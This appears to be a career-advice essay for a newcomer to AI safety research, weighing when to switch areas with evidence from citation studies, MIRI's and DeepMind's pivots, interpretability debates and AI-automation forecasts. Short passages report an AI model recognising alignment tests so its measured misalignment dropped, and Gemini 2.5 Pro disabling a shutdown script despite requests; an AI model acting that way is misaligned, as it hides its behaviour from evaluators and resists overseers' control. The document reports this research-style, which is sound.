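The popularity of the new topic explains only a small part of the advantage for people who moved. When Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year, about four fifths of the difference remained. The advantage was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and had reached about 2.8 percentile points by 2022, so a researcher who switched in 2013 and judged the decision by citations two years later would have seen almost no benefit.

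The evidence that researchers gain from moving further is weaker than it first looks. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the one who stayed closer to their old work published 0.84 more papers a year on average. Their citations differed by about one percentile point, which could be chance. The citation estimates also cover only researchers with papers to cite, so they leave out anyone who moved and then failed to get a paper into either conference. The people who moved furthest may also have been those whose skills transferred best, in which case others couldn't expect the same gain.

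The case for moving to a new area also depends on how much a few excellent papers are worth. If a researcher's total contribution is the number of papers multiplied by their average citation percentile, those who stayed closer to their old work contributed more. But this measure makes a paper at the 99th percentile worth only about twice as much as one at the 50th, and because citations are heavy-tailed, the real ratio may be far larger. Researchers who had moved furthest were the most likely to write a paper in the top 10% or the top 5%. Someone who thinks AI safety needs a few major advances more than many solid papers therefore has better reason to follow the field into new areas.

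Researchers who moved had more impact here, although Hill and colleagues found the reverse almost everywhere. The difference is probably due largely to the kind of move. Someone who worked on image recognition before and after AlexNet changed methods but kept the same problem, audience and conferences, whereas a materials scientist who began studying COVID-19 had to compete with virologists. Bao and colleagues also compared researchers only within two conferences that were turning towards deep learning, so those who didn't switch increasingly fell behind their field.

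### Exploring and then focusing

The studies so far treat exploring and concentrating as alternatives, but *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) looked at the order in which people do them. A hot streak is a period when someone's best work comes close together. The researchers identified these periods from auction prices for 2,128 artists, IMDb ratings for 4,337 directors, and citations over ten years for 20,040 scientists.

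To measure how varied someone's work was, they used entropy, which is low when nearly all the work is of one kind and high when it is spread evenly over many kinds:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of work in style or topic i, and n is the number of works. A scientist with six papers scores 0 if they are all on one topic, 0.39 if they are split evenly between two topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he was working on many different questions. He scored 0.25 during it because he was concentrating on electrospray ionization, which later won him a Nobel Prize.

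Fenn's career was typical in this respect. A period of varied work followed by a period of focus raised the chance that a hot streak would start by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. These are relative increases, so a scientist's 10% chance would become about 12%. Exploring without then focusing, or focusing without having explored first, was associated with a lower chance than usual.

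Success may cause focus rather than the reverse, since a scientist with one celebrated paper can more easily get money and collaborators for a second on the same topic. That explanation doesn't account as well for why varied work came before the hot streak, or why focus alone did worse than chance. Liu and colleagues also counted scientists as exploring when their work was more varied than their own average, so the result doesn't mean that people who explore a lot have more hot streaks than people who don't. The study only covered scientists with careers long enough to analyse, so it excluded anyone who explored for three years and ran out of money.

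Still, exploring first and then settling fits the bandit models, in which people try uncertain options first and stay with one that turns out well. This order also helps explain why a study that only compares switchers with stayers can find so little difference between them, since switchers who never settle and stayers who never explored both miss the combination that did best.

Liu and colleagues also found that scientists tended to work in smaller teams while exploring and in larger ones once a hot streak had begun. The topic they then focused on was usually not the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had tried. So a newcomer who has tried three areas needn't choose the last one, or the one where a first project attracted the most attention.

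### Jobs and degrees

Evidence from outside research uses wages instead of citations. In *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, Topel and Ward (1992) found that pay rises that came with a change of job accounted for at least a third of young American men's wage growth in their first ten years of work, when they made most of their job changes. In the working-paper version, they followed the men at three-month intervals for up to 15 years and found that their jobs lasted longer as time went on.

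The men changed jobs largely because the new ones paid more, so the figures don't mean that changing jobs at random would have raised anyone's pay. The moves also didn't necessarily involve a new kind of work. An engineer who leaves one evaluations team for a better one has changed jobs without changing research area. For Hanna, the finding supports watching for jobs at other employers more than changing fields.

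Malamud's *Discovering One's Talent* comes closer to her question. It compares English students, who specialised early, with Scottish students, who sampled several subjects before choosing one. Scottish graduates were less likely than English graduates to move into an occupation unrelated to their degree. If a degree mainly taught skills for a particular field, they should have been more likely to leave, because they had spent less time on their field and had less to lose. The extra time before choosing had probably helped them find a subject that suited them. Malamud concluded that this better match was worth more than the skills they had missed by specialising later.

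Late specialisation helped in the first years of work but made little difference after that. Malamud (2007) found in *Breadth vs. Depth* that graduates in 1980 who moved into an unrelated occupation earned less at first, but their pay then grew faster, and the difference disappeared after several years. This is mildly reassuring, because people who chose too early mostly recovered and people who took longer to choose didn't fall behind. However, the two countries may differ in other ways that affect careers, and the data on 1980 graduates are old.

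The time needed to catch up also affects how to interpret the studies of scientists. Suppose Hanna does 1 unit of good a year in her present area. If she moves, she does 0.7 units a year for the first two years and 1.2 a year after that. A study of those first two years would find a 30% penalty. That finding would be correct, but to decide whether to move, she would also need to know the longer-term results. She would break even five years after the move, and after ten years she would have done 11 units instead of 10. If she expected her work to matter for only four more years, she would do more good by staying.

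### What citations leave out

Nearly all the evidence on scientists uses citations to measure impact, but safety research can do a lot of good without being cited much. An evaluation that leads a company to delay a dangerous model might have a dozen readers. A governance researcher may spend a year changing one paragraph of a regulation without publishing anything.

Citations may also exaggerate the downside of switching areas. Researchers tend to cite people they know, so part of the drop in citations after a switch may come from being less known in the new area, even if the work is just as good. A drop like that would still hurt Hanna's chances of getting a grant, so she can't ignore it, but it would be weaker evidence of how much good her research does.

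The bias could also go the other way. Yang and colleagues point out that new ideas get more citations when they stay close to established ones, and that major scientific prizes may go to bolder moves. But a low citation count is fair if an outsider's paper has flaws that experts in the area would have spotted. The studies can't separate these cases, and worse research could account for a large share of the penalty.

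### A move within AI safety

None of these studies followed AI safety researchers. The machine learning researchers in the study by Bao and colleagues are the most similar group, since many safety researchers have similar training and publish at the same conferences. How well the other results apply to AI safety depends mainly on how much its research areas differ from one another.

Interpretability, evaluations and oversight seem closely related, because a researcher who moves between them keeps the same programming language, many of the same models and much of the same audience. Such a move might barely show up in the journal measure. It resembles the short moves that were associated with more citations in physics, so a newcomer has little reason to fear making two or three in the first few years, provided they stay in each area long enough to produce something.

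Moving from any of these to governance research or to mathematical theory is more like changing discipline. Hanna would have to learn what counts as a good argument in the new area, and most of the people who could recommend her would be unknown there. The penalties that Hill and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues found are more relevant to such a move. A small step can cover part of the distance, though. For example, an evaluations researcher who starts advising a regulator on how to test models keeps most of their expertise while meeting the people who work on policy.

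Working with people already in the new area may also make switching easier. In machine learning, the share of researchers' co-authors who were new to them rose after 2013, and Bao and colleagues think these new collaborators helped established teams adapt. If Hanna wants to apply for a policy doctorate, a three-month project with a governance researcher would test her fit and give her a possible recommender in the field. Arranging the project before she applies would help her more than explaining in a personal statement why a programmer wants to study regulation.

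## What evidence should make someone change area?

The studies of scientists measured the downsides of changing area, but didn't examine when someone should. AI safety's history is more useful for that question, because researchers have more than once changed their minds about an entire line of work and explained why.

### From mathematical theory to trained models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has changed direction several times, as it described in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations,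 the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would form beliefs and make decisions, because its researchers hoped to understand intelligence from first principles.

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 MIRI prioritised policy and communications over research.

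MIRI said it changed direction because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff, which made it more plausible that dangerous AI would need few new ideas. When MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI didn't cite any proof or experiment showing that agent foundations couldn't work, but a theory that takes 20 years to develop is of little use on that schedule, even if it is correct.

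Much of the rest of the field took up experiments on trained models. Once capable language models existed, researchers could train one to misbehave and test a treatment on it, while theorists still had to reason about systems nobody had built. At MATS, empirical streams now far outnumber theory streams.

Some people didn't change course. A MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage beyond the short term and that it should hire more people for experiments. People can also lose their salary and colleagues while they are still confident in their area. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, some of the theorists tried to carry on elsewhere. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) described losing much of half a year's research time to the decision and the job hunt that followed, then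 going back to the research without having found funding. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that a network of former members had received only fairly small grants and still had no institution to work in.

A lack of early results is a poor reason to abandon theoretical research quickly. *Why AI risk might be solved*, a summary of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's views, says he believes that people can usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of difficulty. Suppose that solvable problems take ten years on average, and that a solution is equally likely to arrive at any time while the problem remains open. A solvable problem then has an 82% chance of still being open after two years, while an impossible one is certain to be. Someone who initially gave the problem a 50% chance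 of being solvable should lower that only to 45% after two years without a solution, and to 27% after ten. MIRI had a better reason to abandon theory, because it believed that time was running out, but that reason depends on how accurate its forecast was.

### The hope of reverse-engineering neural networks

The second change concerns interpretability, and part of it has already gone into reverse.

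In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed treating individual neurons as the building blocks of image-recognition models. But one neuron in the model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took such cases as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network saves space by representing unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, an attempt to interpret the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, succeeded for only 1.7% of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

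Many researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of "features". Only a few features are active at once, and researchers hoped each would stand for one concept. The early results were exciting. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had found millions of features in one of its Claude models. When the researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe code, Claude wrote code with a security flaw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw this as progress towards an MRI scan for AI.

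The hope faded over the next year and a half. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide for outsiders, describes several disappointments. Methods that had worked on tiny models failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it learned little in the first six months about whether the method would work. It had reduced the autoencoders' approximation error but didn't know how small the error needed to be. It learned much more from tests that the method could fail. For example, the team had predicted that a probe built on a sparse autoencoder would hold up better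 on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

Anthropic's alignment tests had found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This simpler method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, despite all the work that had gone into developing them.

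Nanda had already given up hope of full reverse-engineering by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. That December his team announced that it would stop pursuing this goal and instead choose problems by their importance for safety, using whatever method worked. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team still thought sparse autoencoders were good for discovering things nobody was looking for, and it didn't want everyone to abandon full reverse-engineering.

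Leo Gao at OpenAI was among those who stayed with it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most of the connections are zero, so each neuron has only a few. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares the results with a well-known circuit (the part of a network that carries out one task) from 2022, which had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The new method explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in small models that the researchers trained for the purpose. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work a "very ambitious bet". One reader of Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because AI systems inherit more detail from the world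 than a person can hold in mind.

Then the evidence on neurons changed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread its founding examples, and that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, such as pointed faces and certain car fronts. Using modern AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, the estimate is about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is a neuron's response in one direction, positive or negative).

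Some people at OpenAI called this a historic moment. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". Nanda also thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and worries that a neuron with a harmless main function could contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with others. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, adds that the old 1.7% and the new 90% measure different things. Even on generous assumptions, understanding 90% of neurons could still leave researchers unable to fully explain many behaviours. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and researchers have an independent 90% chance of understanding each one, the chance that they understand all 20 is only 12%.

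Someone who left interpretability in 2023 because only 1.7% of neurons made sense was relying on a number that depended on the tools as much as on the network. Cammarata was one of the people who left, and *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that he was "pessimistic" about the field's progress when he did.

### Evidence about oneself, the area and other people

Once Hanna has started work, she will see evidence of how she is doing, whether the area is still promising, and what other people are choosing. The table gives rough judgements of how soon each kind of evidence arrives and how much she should trust it.

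| Evidence | How soon it arrives | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Her progress | One to three months per project | Weak from one project, fair from several |
| A mentor's feedback | Days or weeks | Good on the quality of her work, weaker on how far she could go |
| Her motivation | Every day | Poor from week to week, good if it stays low for months |
| A key result fails | Often one to three years after the first claims | Good if several teams see the failure |
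| Someone solves the problem | Rarely, and with little warning | Good once others have checked the solution |
| AI systems take over the work | Within weeks of a new model | Good for any task she can hand over and check |
| The area fills up or empties | With each application round | Good on competition, poor on whether the area matters |

Most of the evidence Hanna gets quickly is about herself, while evidence about the area mostly comes slowly, so she can easily mistake one for the other. After three failed experiments, she will probably find criticism of evaluations more convincing. She can check for this by asking whether a colleague whose experiments are going well has also become more pessimistic about evaluations.

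Steady publication doesn't show that an area is useful, because a project can achieve nothing without the people working on it ever finding out. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* calls this "hidden failure" and attributes it to the difficulty of measuring impact on AI risk. It reports that Holden Karnofsky puts the chance that his own actions are making things worse at 49%, and that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 partly because of similar doubts.

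A solved problem is easier to recognise, at least when it is small. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after users had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Anyone who had planned to spend a year studying that behaviour with complicated tools would have needed a new question, though not necessarily a new area.

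Hanna can test whether AI systems can take over her work by giving a new model the task she finished last month and comparing the results. If the model does as well in an hour, she should stop specialising in that task, regardless of forecasts about research as a whole.

Other people's moves are the hardest evidence to interpret. When researchers leave an area, they may know something Hanna doesn't, but they also leave more undone for those who remain. Suppose that the value of work in an area is proportional to the chance that its approach works times the square root of the number of people there. If that chance falls from 40% to 14%, an area with 90 people would have to shrink to about 11 for one more person to add as much as before. So an emptier area is rarely a sufficient reason to stay after seriously bad news. If people are leaving only because a grant ended or another topic became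 popular, the chance hasn't fallen, and staying becomes more valuable.

### What one bad result should change

Suppose Hanna has joined an interpretability team and gives its approach a 40% chance of working. Then a careful experiment gives a disappointing result, one that is four times as likely if the approach doesn't work as if it does. To update her estimate, she can imagine 100 approaches like this one, of which 40 work and 60 don't. If the disappointing result turns up for 20% of those that work and 80% of those that don't, she would see it 8 times among the first group and 48 times among the second. The chance that her approach works is now

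8 / (8 + 48) = 14%

Even a fall that large doesn't settle whether she should leave. Suppose her work is worth 10 units a year if the approach works and 2 if it doesn't, because other researchers can still use her tools. Her expected output has fallen from 5.2 units a year to about 3.1. In evaluations she could do 3.5 units a year once settled, but she would lose 2.5 units in the first year while she learned the work and got to know people. Moving would gain her about 0.36 units a year, so she would need seven years to break even.

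If her skills carried over and halved that loss, she would break even in three and a half years. She might not have to leave interpretability. If she could learn a different method there for a loss of only 0.5 units and also produce 3.5 a year, she would break even in about 17 months. Nanda's team did something similar when it dropped sparse autoencoders but kept its people and most of their skills.

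The same result can justify leaving if the alternative is better. If evaluations work were worth 5 units a year to her, she was right to stay before the experiment, when she expected 5.2 units a year from staying. After the experiment, she would gain nearly 1.9 units a year by moving and break even in about 16 months.

Hanna will rarely know that a result is exactly four times as likely if the approach fails as if it works. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the experiment was badly designed, and that a badly designed experiment would disappoint half the time whether or not the approach works. The result is then less than twice as likely if the approach fails as if it works, and her estimate falls only to 26%. She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second, independent result of the same strength would lower her estimate from 14% to 4%, but a paper that reuses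 the first team's data and method would hardly change it.

If a better test is due soon, she can wait for it. In the example with 3.5 units a year, she loses less than 0.2 units by waiting half a year, but would lose 2.5 by moving for a bad reason.

### Rules for reviewing and leaving

Nanda's team has published specific rules for deciding when to stop a research project. For exploratory projects, it aims to see within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers set the period in advance, pause every few days to ask whether they have found anything, and preferably review the project with someone who isn't on it. If they have no results on a concrete task by the end, they can extend the period once, for another fixed time. The team says that slower kinds of research need longer periods. A trial of a whole research area should probably last between six months and two years.

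A fixed review date keeps Hanna from drifting and lets her stop asking every week whether she should be doing something else. But the date may fall just before an important result. Reviewing more often doesn't solve this, because each review is another chance to be misled. Suppose the area suits her, but in any month there is a 10% chance that things look bad enough to make her leave. If she reviews every month and leaves after the first bad one, she has a 72% chance of leaving within a year. If she leaves only after two bad months in a row, the chance is about 10%, provided that one bad month doesn't make the next more likely.

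**Written conditions for leaving**, set in advance, make it harder to explain away a disappointment. Hanna might write that she'll leave evaluations if, after a year, neither of two mentors would trust her to run a small project alone. The condition has to be one that would change her mind. Nanda's team tracked approximation error for months without knowing what any value of it implied, but it also made a prediction about unfamiliar data that could be proved false, and was. Written conditions also can't cover events that nobody foresees. In 2017, nobody at MIRI would have thought to list Senate questions about extinction as a reason to reconsider.

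**A minimum stay** keeps slow learners from quitting too early. In the earlier example of Hanna's two learning curves, evaluations overtook governance only in week 10, so a six-month minimum would have prevented the mistake. But a minimum stay can also keep someone in an area after their reason for being there has gone. Hanna should allow herself to leave early if she comes to think the work is harmful, her health suffers, or she loses her funding or mentor. Someone who expects their work to matter for only a few more years should choose a shorter minimum.

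**Outside advice** helps because an adviser hasn't spent a year on the project. But the adviser hears only Hanna's version, and few people are neutral, since both those who stayed in an area and those who left have reasons to justify their choice. She could ask one of each about the same result.

### Staying too long and leaving too soon

Hanna can't get back the year she has spent on interpretability, so it isn't a reason to stay. The skills and contacts she gained are a reason, but only as far as they help her do more in future. To separate the two, she can imagine waking up with her present skills and no memory of how she got them. If she wouldn't apply to her own team, she is probably staying because of the year she has spent there.

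Nanda's team thinks that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas and that few give up too early. People also tend to work longer on methods they enjoy, and the team notices a bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques among interpretability researchers, including its own members.

Others think the field gives up too easily. One reader of the team's post argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked how Newton or Darwin would have coped with a demand for results within ten years. The reader felt that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements and "given up" on understanding intelligence. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some people to do it, but thinks too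 many already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a more specific worry about measuring everything by practical tasks. It argues that interpretability takes extra effort and then has to compete with simpler methods on their own tests, so the research that survives is whatever passes the tests, even if it explains little.

For a newcomer, the team's advice is more convincing. Darwin could spend decades on one question because he didn't need a grant, while Hanna has six months of savings and no record that would persuade a funder to wait. She can also keep the question and change the approach, as the team recommends for hard problems.

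Following fashion means leaving too soon repeatedly, which loses more work. Suppose someone joined interpretability when it was popular in 2024, moved to evaluations after the DeepMind announcement in December 2025, and returned ten months later after Cammarata's essay. At 2.5 units a move, they would lose 5 units, more than a full year's work in either area. They would also arrive late each time. Nanda's team thinks it is much easier to have a large impact on a newly opened topic, such as how reasoning models work, than on sparse autoencoders, which hundreds of papers have already covered in detail.

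### When to defer to senior researchers

Newcomers should usually give a lot of weight to what experienced people think. Hanna has read a few dozen papers, but a senior researcher has seen many projects fail that nobody wrote about. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* argues that direct arguments about AI risk are unlikely to be persuasive without some reason to think that the people who disagree have made a mistake, and suggests posting such arguments publicly to see how others respond. Similarly, if Hanna thinks she has found a fatal flaw in an area, she should show her argument to someone who works there before acting on it.

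But advice that is good for each newcomer can be bad for the field if they all get it from the same person. Suppose 100 newcomers have to choose between two areas, only one of which will turn out to be useful. Each would choose correctly 60% of the time alone, while a senior researcher would be right 75% of the time. If the value of the work is again the square root of the number of people in the useful area, the averages are:

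| How they choose | Average value |
|---|---|
| All follow one senior researcher | 7.5 |
| Each decides alone | 7.7 |
| Ten groups each follow a different senior researcher | 8.6 |

Following one senior researcher does slightly worse than deciding alone, even though each newcomer is more likely to be right, because there is a 25% chance that nobody ends up in the useful area. Following ten different researchers is best, but only if they judge independently. If they all learned from each other, the result would move back towards 7.5. If each extra person added as much as the last, deferring would be better than deciding alone in every case.

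Something like this may have happened in interpretability. Another reader of the DeepMind post, who had doubted the approach for years, said the outcome was foreseeable. He or she blamed the approach's long dominance on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team. Such outcomes are easy to call foreseeable afterwards, and Cammarata's results suggest that the sceptics may have been too confident as well. The same deference could now lead researchers to abandon the area. A newcomer who avoids sparse autoencoders only because Nanda's team dropped them is deferring as much as one who took them up because of Olah.

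Being close to the work doesn't make someone right. *I Can See Everything* quotes one observer as saying that, in October 2026, people at OpenAI who didn't work on interpretability were much more excited by Cammarata's essay than interpretability researchers were. In 2024, some of the most hopeful people were interpretability researchers.

Hanna can rely more on the facts senior researchers give her than on their advice about whether to switch. They can tell her which results other teams have reproduced, which projects ended quietly, and how long a good project usually takes. When one of them recommends leaving an area, she can ask what evidence changed their mind and when they saw it. If three advisers all mention the same blog post, she can count their views as one opinion because they share a source.

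## How should the prospect of automated AI research change the choice?

Most of the calculations so far allowed several years, and often ten, for Hanna's work to be useful. AI systems may take over much of AI research before then. If so, she has less time to benefit from what she learns, and some of the skills she has been testing may stop being scarce.

### How soon it might happen

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

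In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark, who works at Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor, with no human involved, will exist by the end of 2028. The blogger thezvi was slightly more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Thezvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

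These dates change a lot. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back by about three years, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

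Hanna is unlikely to forecast better than these people, but she can follow thezvi's advice to avoid any plan that fails if the crucial events come in 2027 or has no fallback if they come later.

### Less time to repay training

In the earlier example with five years of work left, a year of training had to raise output by more than a quarter to be worthwhile. With ten years left, a gain of 11% would be enough. With three years left it would take 50%, and with two the training would have to double Hanna's output. Exploration is also worth less when fewer years are left, which is why Hanna's trial year gained her much more over ten years than over two.

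However, the forecasts don't cover when human work will stop being useful. A superhuman AI researcher would replace people who improve AI models, but a regulator would still need staff who could explain a test result to a minister. Governments or companies might also slow development, which would give everyone more time. So Hanna would probably have longer to do useful work in governance research than in running experiments, unless the decisions that matter most come early. If AI did beat top experts at virtually all tasks, little of either job would be left.

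### What AI systems already do

AI agents can already do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on a Claude model ten known faults to fix, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept adjusting the method to improve the model's scores. The best methods reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the model's other abilities. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't been optimising for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

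Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. Eight hours is short for a research project, so the comparison doesn't show what the same people could have done in a month. The result is still bad news for a newcomer who hoped to specialise in exactly this kind of task.

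Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. This is part of scalable oversight, a harder problem. According to Clark, the agents beat a method designed by Anthropic's researchers, but only at a small scale, and the result hadn't carried over to a model in actual use.

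Some AI safety research tasks come with a score that an agent can use to check whether it has succeeded. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks" and includes among them making models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. People still have to decide which scores are worth raising, work out what could go wrong, and interpret surprising results. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) likewise thinks current AI is best suited to designing and running experiments, and treats the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for as a separate problem.

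Reports from inside the companies fit this division. OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). At Anthropic, progress sped up largely because people used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder summarises METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

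### Which skills become scarce

Partial automation can change which of Hanna's strengths matters most. Suppose an evaluations project takes her colleagues 100 hours, with 60 spent building and running tests and 40 spent choosing the question, checking the results and explaining them. If Hanna is twice as fast as her colleagues at building and running tests, she needs 70 hours. If she is instead twice as fast at the other tasks, she needs 80, so speed at building and running tests is worth more.

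If AI makes the building and running ten times faster for everyone, her colleagues need 6 hours for that part and 40 for the rest, or 46 in total. Being twice as fast at the automated part saves her only 3 hours, while being twice as fast at the rest saves her 20. Her clean code, once her main advantage in evaluations, now matters very little.

Todd (2025) used a similar argument in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* to predict which skills would gain value. The list included using AI to solve real problems, management, research taste, and getting things done in government. Todd was much less sure about coding and applied mathematics. Automation can increase demand for people at first. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in a typical American bank branch from 21 to 13, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks therefore opened more branches and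 employed more tellers in total for about two decades, until online banking reduced teller jobs.

The list may soon be out of date. Todd wrote in June 2025 that AI could do software tasks of about an hour. By May 2026, Clark was citing METR's estimate that AI could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person about 12 hours. Research taste may not remain a human advantage either. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to match METR's findings, it typically implied that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This result is inferred from a model, not measured, but Chen and colleagues also found that experienced people's ideas didn't help the agents.

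Choosing questions involves two skills. One is thinking of a method that might improve a given score, which agents can already do quite well. The other is noticing that the score measures the wrong thing. Hanna should practise the second, for example by taking an evaluation that an agent has built and looking for ways a dangerous model could pass it. This is also useful safety work, because automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets their errors go undetected, as Chen and colleagues note.

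Researchers have traditionally developed judgement by running many experiments. If agents run them all, a newcomer could spend a year approving results without learning why experiments go wrong. Hanna might do her first few projects largely by hand, then repeat parts of them with agents. That would take longer, but she would be better able to notice when an agent's result was too good to be true.

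The effect on theory is harder to predict. In May 2026, Clark saw only early signs that AI could help produce new mathematics, but the systems have improved a great deal since. The ability to prove difficult theorems is therefore a weaker reason to choose theory than it was, though someone still has to decide which theorems would make an AI system safer. In governance research, drafting and summarising are easy to automate, but Todd expects citizens to keep wanting real people to make decisions. An official who trusts Hanna will probably still want to talk to her.

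### Rankings that expire sooner

tlevin's ranking of technical research and governance reversed in eleven months, and opinions on interpretability have changed at least as fast. If AI speeds up research, a method could go from promising to obsolete within a single fellowship. This favours skills that Hanna can take with her, but by less than it may seem.

Suppose a newcomer who specialised in one area would do 1.5 units of good a year, but only 0.8 if that area became obsolete and she had to move. With general skills, she would do 1.2 a year in any area. If the area has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete after each year, specialising averages 1.37 units a year over five years, which is clearly better than general skills. At 30%, it averages 1.19, which is slightly worse.

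But if her work will matter for only two years, specialising is better even at 30%, because she will probably finish before the area becomes obsolete. A shorter horizon therefore favours specialising, even though faster change favours transferable skills. Someone who expects the most dramatic forecasts to come true should learn whatever an employer needs now. Transferable skills matter most to people who expect the field to change quickly and expect to still be needed in it in five years.

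### Todd's three scenarios

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Benjamin Todd described three ways the next few years could go. In the fastest, the leading companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, as people there expect, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working well or become too expensive, and progress levels off, possibly for several decades.

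Todd gave two opposing arguments about which scenario to plan for. The argument for urgency is that the fastest scenario is the most dangerous, because the world would be least prepared and few people would be working on the problem. If that scenario doesn't happen, someone who planned for it probably still has most of their other options.

The opposing argument is that a new student can do very little by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might have 10 or even 100 times as much influence as a recent graduate, and that could be worth the risk of being too late. Todd suggested a compromise in which younger people usually plan for a scenario a little longer than the shortest one, while senior people can concentrate on the shortest.

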